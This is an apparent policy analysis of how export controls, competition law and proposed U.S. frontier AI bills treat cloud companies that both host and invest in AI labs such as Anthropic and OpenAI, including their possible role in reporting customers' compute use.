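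There is strong evidence that cloud companies have access to labs' secrets, but little evidence that they have misused them. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, but the contract may have allowed this. Staff didn't assess whether any company had broken the law.

### Barriers to misuse

A contract could let only named engineers use a lab's chip requests and bar those engineers from working on the cloud company's own models for a time. It can't keep the requests from the chip team, which needs them to do its job. It is also hard to keep the information from senior managers. Amazon's chief executive, for example, is responsible for both Trainium chips and Nova models. The FTC found that information flowed through regular meetings, emails and staff exchanges, and a lab would struggle to check what people remembered afterwards.

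Technical barriers work better for weights and prompts. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, so the machine's owner can't read it. A lab can also rent machines and run its models itself instead of giving the cloud company a copy. Neither method hides how many chips the lab rents or when it uses them, and encryption doesn't help when the lab has to explain what it wants from a future chip.

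Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data from its business users to compete with them. Amazon made a similar promise to the European Commission in 2022, when it agreed not to use independent sellers' private data to help its own retail business. A lab that sells its models through Amazon Bedrock is in much the same position as those sellers, because Amazon runs the marketplace and also offers competing products.

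Article 6(2) should cover records of how customers use Claude on Bedrock, if the Commission treats Bedrock as part of AWS or as a service provided with it. It is less clear how the article applies to chip design, because Anthropic's engineers advise Amazon in a joint project, and Amazon could argue that their advice isn't data from Anthropic's use of the cloud. The designation also doesn't cover Google Cloud, so Anthropic would have this protection on AWS and Azure but not there.

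### Whether a choice of models reduces lock-in

Cloud companies say that offering many labs' models protects customers from lock-in, while critics think it ties customers more closely to the cloud. The two sides are partly describing different kinds of dependence, since a customer can depend on a lab, a cloud company or both.

Suppose a hospital has built an application on Bedrock that summarises patients' records with Claude. Its programmers can replace Claude with GPT by changing the model's name in their code, adjusting the instructions and testing the results. If the hospital leaves AWS for Azure, they also have to move the records, rebuild the permissions and replace any Amazon tools the application uses. The hospital may also owe AWS money if it has committed to spending a set amount.

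The catalogue therefore makes it easier for customers to switch labs, but it also removes a reason to leave the cloud. If AWS sold only Nova, a hospital that wanted Claude would have to deal with another company and might move more of its business there. In the British inquiry, the CMA provisionally found that access to models wasn't yet a strong influence on customers' choice of cloud, though it might become one. OpenAI's models have since reached AWS and Google Cloud, which gives customers even less reason to choose a cloud for its models.

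Starting in January, the EU's Data Act will stop cloud companies from charging customers to switch, according to GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026). But moving the application remains the hard part. The hospital could move its records to Azure free of charge and still have to rewrite the software that depended on Amazon's tools.

Labs gain more clearly from selling through several clouds. When only Azure could offer OpenAI's models through an API, Microsoft could hold back a large part of OpenAI's business. Now OpenAI can threaten to promote its models elsewhere. Anthropic told the East Anglian Daily Times in 2024 that it was an independent company, and its position has since strengthened because it can train and sell models on all three clouds.

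But three clouds is still a small number, and Anthropic depends heavily on their marketplaces for sales. A new lab would want to sell through the same marketplaces and would probably need to rent chips from at least one of the same companies. Amazon told The Independent (*Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*) that its investment was helping "to spur entry and competition in generative AI". That is plausible for competition between labs, since Anthropic needed a great deal of money and computing to challenge OpenAI. The investment does much less for competition between clouds, because a smaller cloud company can't easily match it.

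## Classifying by company, by activity or by layer

Governments have three main ways to decide which rules apply to a company such as Amazon: by the company's identity, by its activity in a particular transaction, or by the layer of a package that it supplies. Most rules combine these methods. For example, BIS's licence requirement for a data centre in Frankfurt depends on an activity, providing computing power, and on where the customer is headquartered. Separating the methods is still useful because hybrid relationships cause different problems for each.

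### Named lists and headquarters

A list of names is quick to use. An employee of TSMC can find Amazon on BIS's list of approved chip designers in a minute, without knowing anything about Trainium. Checking where a company has its headquarters is nearly as quick if the company is famous, and a company can't get around that test by moving a server. Classifying by company also lets a government act on a concern it can't measure technically, as the Pentagon did when it decided it couldn't trust Anthropic.

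A drawback of classifying by company is that one status covers nearly everything the company does. The exclusion for American companies lets Amazon receive 1,000 H100s in Singapore without a licence for that destination, whether it plans to use them for its own shop, rent them to OpenAI or host another lab's model.

A company's status can also exclude its close partners. Amazon's approval as a designer doesn't extend to Anthropic, although Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. It might if Amazon controlled the lab, but establishing whether one company controls another is slow. Britain's competition authority took 15 months to decide what kind of influence Microsoft had over OpenAI. Lists are therefore easy to read but take a lot of work to keep accurate, since officials have to review applications and follow changes of ownership.

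### What the company does

Classifying by activity puts each duty on the company that can carry it out. A company that runs a data centre can find out who its customers are, and a company that trains a model can test it. A company's duties also change with its role, so Amazon will take on a hardware seller's duties when it starts shipping Trainium3 to outside buyers next year, without anyone having to reclassify it.

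But companies can move an activity to another company by rewriting a contract. For example, AWS could avoid a duty on model operators by moving customers from Claude in Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs.

The same activity can also be counted twice, under two companies. Suppose a lab rents 800 H100s in Frankfurt from Microsoft and uses all of them to answer questions for one Chinese bank. If BIS's November rule covers a model's answers as well as raw computing, the lab provides computing power to the bank directly and Microsoft provides it indirectly. Both might apply for a licence for the same chips, or each might wait for the other to apply.

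Activity rules probably take the most work to administer, because companies and officials have to establish the facts of each transaction and, for a rental, keep those facts up to date until it ends.

### Layers of a package

Classifying by layer suits buyers such as a health ministry, which can see from a five-layer list whether an offer lacks security software. The Commerce Department can also check a package from one application, without following every later sale. This makes classification by layer fairly easy to administer, apart from disputes over how to divide a package's price among the layers.

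Classifying by layer sorts products, however, and leaves out ties between suppliers, such as Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Officials can also count a hosted model twice, as a cloud service in Layer 1 and as a model in Layer 3, unless they split the fee between the two layers.

Commerce uses layers to hand out help, so companies want credit for as much as possible. If a government based obligations on the same layers, companies would want to report less. For example, AWS could charge $19 for computing and $1 for a model instead of $10 for each. The value it supplied in the model layer would fall by 90%, though the customer would get the same service for the same $20.

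### Five companies under each method

The table applies each method to the companies as they stood in late 2026. Its last column uses the layers of the American AI Exports Program.

| | By company | By activity | By layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | American; BIS-approved chip designer | Designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing, hosts outside models, trains its own | Could supply all five. Contested: whether it also provides the Claude and GPT models it hosts |
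| Google | American; BIS-approved chip designer | The same activities as Amazon | Could supply all five, with the same doubt about hosted models |
| Microsoft | American; BIS-approved chip designer | The same activities as Amazon, and probably has rights to use OpenAI's chip design | Could supply all five, with the same doubt about hosted models |
| OpenAI | American; not on BIS's original list of designers | Trains and sells models. Contested: whether it is the only designer of Jalapeño | Models and applications; no hardware while it keeps Jalapeño for itself |
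| Anthropic | American; not on BIS's original list; a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon | Trains and sells models, and runs them on other companies' machines. Missing: a category for its work on Trainium | Models and applications |

Amazon's contested cell depends on what "providing" means in the Commerce Department's notice. Commerce could define the provider as the company that operates the model. That would be easy to check, but labs would drop out of Layer 3 whenever a cloud company ran their models. Defining the provider as the model's owner would match the existing ownership test, and the provider would stay the same whichever company sold the model. This second definition seems better for a programme meant to promote American models.

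It is unclear whether Broadcom's contribution to OpenAI's Jalapeño chip makes Broadcom a designer too. A foundry needs one company to vouch for the chip, so BIS could resolve this by letting joint designers choose one of themselves to do so, provided that company accepted liability for the data sheet.

The lack of a category for Anthropic matters little for export controls, because Amazon owns Trainium and is responsible for it. It matters more for competition, because Anthropic's advice on the chip can reveal Anthropic's plans to a rival.

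### Cloud companies as checkers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes giving cloud companies a formal role as intermediaries between governments and AI labs. They would verify their customers' identities and report large training runs. Reporting would require them to determine whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one (workload classification) and to add up the computing operations (compute accounting).

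A cloud company can do much of this from its rental records and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, supports using training compute as the measure because it is fairly easy to define and verify, and correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do. A high threshold also spares small developers.

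The measure is becoming less reliable, though. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, will become less effective as labs shift effort away from it. Reinforcement learning also makes workloads harder to classify, because a model writing thousands of practice answers looks much like a model serving customers.

Labs that use several suppliers, as Anthropic already does for chips, create another gap. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 operations, and a lab trains a model for 6 × 10^25 operations on AWS and then another 6 × 10^25 on Google Cloud. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither cloud company has hosted a run above the threshold. Only the lab, or a government that receives reports of runs well below the threshold, could add up the parts.

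It is harder to tell whether a cloud company would report fairly. Amazon supplies and partly owns Anthropic, so it has reasons to overlook a problem, but it also competes with Anthropic, which gives it a reason to report too eagerly. These motives don't reliably cancel out, and which is stronger may depend on who at Amazon makes the decision.

Amazon's reported warning in June about Claude Fable shows that a single report can have large consequences, even if the lab considers the flaw minor.

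Suppliers can also know too little about their customers. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Huang said he had been unaware of it.

A cloud company can probably be trusted to report a customer's chip use but not to judge whether a rival's model is dangerous. A report of the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates leaves little room for favouritism, and an inspector can check it against the bills. Whether a model is dangerous is a matter of opinion, and a competitor's opinion will always be suspect.

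The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the bills before Congress, has a useful standard for that second job. Its July text would bar a large developer from hiring an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all be ineligible to audit Anthropic. Google might pass that test for OpenAI, since it has no announced stake in the lab, but it could hardly meet the bill's further requirement that licensed verifiers show independence from the AI industry.

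Several safeguards would also reduce the risks of the counting job. The cloud company could send its reports from a compliance office that has no contact with its model team, and use the same form for every customer. The lab could get a copy and a few days to correct it, unless warning the lab would defeat the report's purpose. Government inspectors could check a sample of reports, as well as some months in which the cloud company reported nothing.

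A lab that loses access to computing because of a cloud company's report would also need somewhere to complain. Lawfare describes how a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law, could enforce those rules, with appeals going to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The same appeal route could work for the lab.

Rules that rely on cloud companies to check their customers don't help much with Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini on Google's own chips, because Google would be reporting on itself. Such rules therefore also need to include direct inspection of companies that supply their own computing. Otherwise, labs that rent computing will face closer scrutiny than Google DeepMind.

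### Regulating the developer as an entity

A government could instead regulate the lab directly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. An advantage for hybrid relationships is that Anthropic would have the same duties whether a customer bought Claude through Bedrock, Foundry or Google Cloud.

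It is hard to decide which entity to regulate when the chip, the data centre and the model have different owners. For example, Google could design a chip, a financing company could buy it, Anthropic could train Claude on it, and AWS could sell the model. The definition of "frontier developer" in the July FRONTIER text is workable for this case. It covers a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or initiated its training, so Anthropic is responsible whoever owns the chips.

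The definition works less well for a commissioned model. OpenAI has agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's products. If Amazon ordered one large enough, OpenAI would have trained it and Amazon might have "initiated" the training, which would make both companies its developer. When someone adapts an existing model, the count of operations also includes that model's original training. Under a literal reading, a hospital that fine-tuned a very large open model could become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report before offering the adapted model to others.

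The heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft applied the $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer. That draft would not have covered a lab that was funded by a cloud company and trained a dangerous model before it had any sales. Under the July text, such a lab would at least have the basic duties.

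Spending figures may be misleading for cloud companies. The text counts amounts "attributable to" AI training, without limiting them to the company's own models. Suppose a lab pays AWS $2 billion for training, and AWS spends $1.2 billion on the chips and electricity. If Amazon had also trained a frontier model, the $2 billion might count as the lab's spending and the $1.2 billion as Amazon's. Amazon could then move into a higher tier partly because of its customers' work.

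Company totals include affiliates, which the bill defines by control "through an intermediary". Legal definitions normally also mention direct control, so the omission is probably a drafting error. Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't make the two companies affiliates. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points to a requirement that large developers disclose their beneficial owners, which would at least show officials who holds such stakes.

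After training, a developer can also be responsible for weights that another company controls. A large developer would need a plan to protect its unpublished weights, but Anthropic can't enter the accounts that hold Claude's weights on Bedrock. If someone stole Claude from AWS, Anthropic would presumably have to report the theft, and the same commentary puts the deadline at 72 hours, but Anthropic could hardly report it until AWS told it. The two companies can deal with this in a contract, though a court might still have to decide when the 72 hours began.

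An entity-based system can be hard to run even though it involves few companies. The July bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write several sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill creates this position in a single line among its definitions. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, which is odd because labs keep finding ways to train good models with less computing.

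### The cloud host in three bills

Three frontier AI bills were before Congress or circulating as drafts in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act places obligations on developers and on the organisations that verify their work, but none on a cloud host that runs someone else's model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). AWS could still be "deploying" Claude under the bill, since the term covers making a model available to others. This would have little effect on AWS because the duties tied to deployment apply to developers.

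This could cause trouble in an emergency. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As with the June letter about Fable and Mythos, an order that named only Anthropic might leave the copy on AWS's Bedrock running. Officials would presumably make Anthropic tell AWS to stop, but the bill would be clearer if it covered hosts.

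The bill would still improve on that letter. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could also ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding certain obligations of their own, whereas Hashim and colleagues say none of the December bills overrides stronger state laws.

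Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A cloud company could then check whether a model had been approved before adding it to its catalogue, but it isn't clear whether the law would require this check. The company might also need instructions on what to do if a model lost its approval after thousands of customers had started using it.

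The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the draft's requirements as duties of "frontier labs". Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If AWS ran an agent with the wrong permissions and the agent damaged another company's systems, AWS and the lab that developed the model would probably argue about whose mistake it was.

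The SAFE draft could also affect cloud companies by letting officials make a developer limit the inputs it uses to build frontier models, since computing power is one of the main inputs. A cloud company's records would be an obvious way to check such a limit, which would again raise the question of whether the company can police its own customer.

Hashim and colleagues mention no duties for cloud hosts in any of the three bills. Their comparison is short and could have left out a minor clause, so it is weaker evidence about MONITOR and SAFE than the July text is about FRONTIER. But bills without such duties would resemble California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which put obligations only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's earlier SB 1047, which never became law, would also have bound companies that supply computing power.

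### The case for leaving the categories alone

A single category for hybrid companies would combine largely unrelated risks. BIS wants to know whether a chip will help the Chinese military, while a hospital wants to know who can read its records. Amazon can therefore be both an approved chip designer for BIS and an unsuitable host for the hospital.

The relationships also change faster than legislation. OpenAI's models went from being available on one large cloud to three in about six months of 2026. A law written that January might have defined a special category for an exclusive partner such as Microsoft, and by the end of October no company would have fit it. Rules about exporting a chip or training a model did not need rewriting when these partnerships changed.

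Some of the gaps are also deliberate. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal draft that focused on developers of powerful models and left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope. Regulating fewer companies reduces paperwork and opposition. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, doubts how much rules on frontier development can achieve, because governments can't easily verify what developers are doing, but he considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI.

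These are good arguments against a new category, but they don't justify leaving the host's duties undefined. When someone steals a model from a cloud company's servers or the government orders a shutdown, the host may be the only company that can act. Congress could require hosts to notify the developer of a theft within a fixed time and to obey a lawful order to stop running a model. Both duties would apply to any company that hosts a frontier model, whatever other business it has with the developer.
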